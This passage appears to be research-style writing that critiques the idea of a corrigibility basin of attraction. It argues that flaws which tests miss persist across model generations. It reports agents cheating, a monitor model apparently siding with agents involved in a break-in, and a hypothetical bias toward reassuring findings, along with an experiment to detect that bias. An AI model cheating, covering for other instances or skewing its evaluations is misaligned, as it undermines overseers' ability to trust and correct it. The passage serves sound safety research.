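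*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay criticising Christiano's claim, accepts that an AI might want to help but doubts that it would know what to fix. It compares alignment to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they see, but for the ship to survive an ocean storm ten years later, they also have to predict what salt, wear and large waves will do to it.

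After an AI has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives, it might discover a desire that it had never had the means to pursue. The AI can examine itself beforehand, but it would be guessing about most such changes, just as its developers would.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which tests can reveal 70. If each new generation fixes half of the detectable flaws that remain, about two of the 70 are left after five generations. The developer sees a 97% improvement, but the other 30 flaws are still there. More copies of the model could speed up the repairs without making those 30 easier to find.

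The essay concludes that corrigibility developed in this way will almost certainly not survive such changes. It bases this on attempts to imagine flaws that tests would miss, and admits that the exercise could exaggerate the risk by producing far-fetched ones. The essay agrees that better tools for examining models could help by revealing some of the 30 hidden flaws, but expects the benefit to level off quickly.

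There is some evidence that a model can recognise its own bad habits in another instance, at least when it has clear rules to apply and instructions to look for violations. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 identified cheating by agents running the same model. But GPT-5.6 Sol often took the agents' point of view when it read the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in.

A preference for reassuring findings would be harder to catch than cheating, because it doesn't have to break any rule. An instance might ask for another experiment whenever a report criticised the new model, but accept favourable reports without asking for more. Each request could be reasonable on its own, so another copy reading it would find nothing to correct.

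Researchers could test for the pattern by writing 100 pairs of reports with equally strong evidence, one favourable to the new model and one unfavourable. If the instances asked for more evidence on 60 of the unfavourable reports but only 30 of the favourable ones, they would be biased, even if none of them was aware of it. To find out whether a population could correct such a bias, researchers could train the bias into a small model and have copies of that model prepare the training data for a successor. They would then test the successor on the same 100 pairs to see whether the gap had narrowed.
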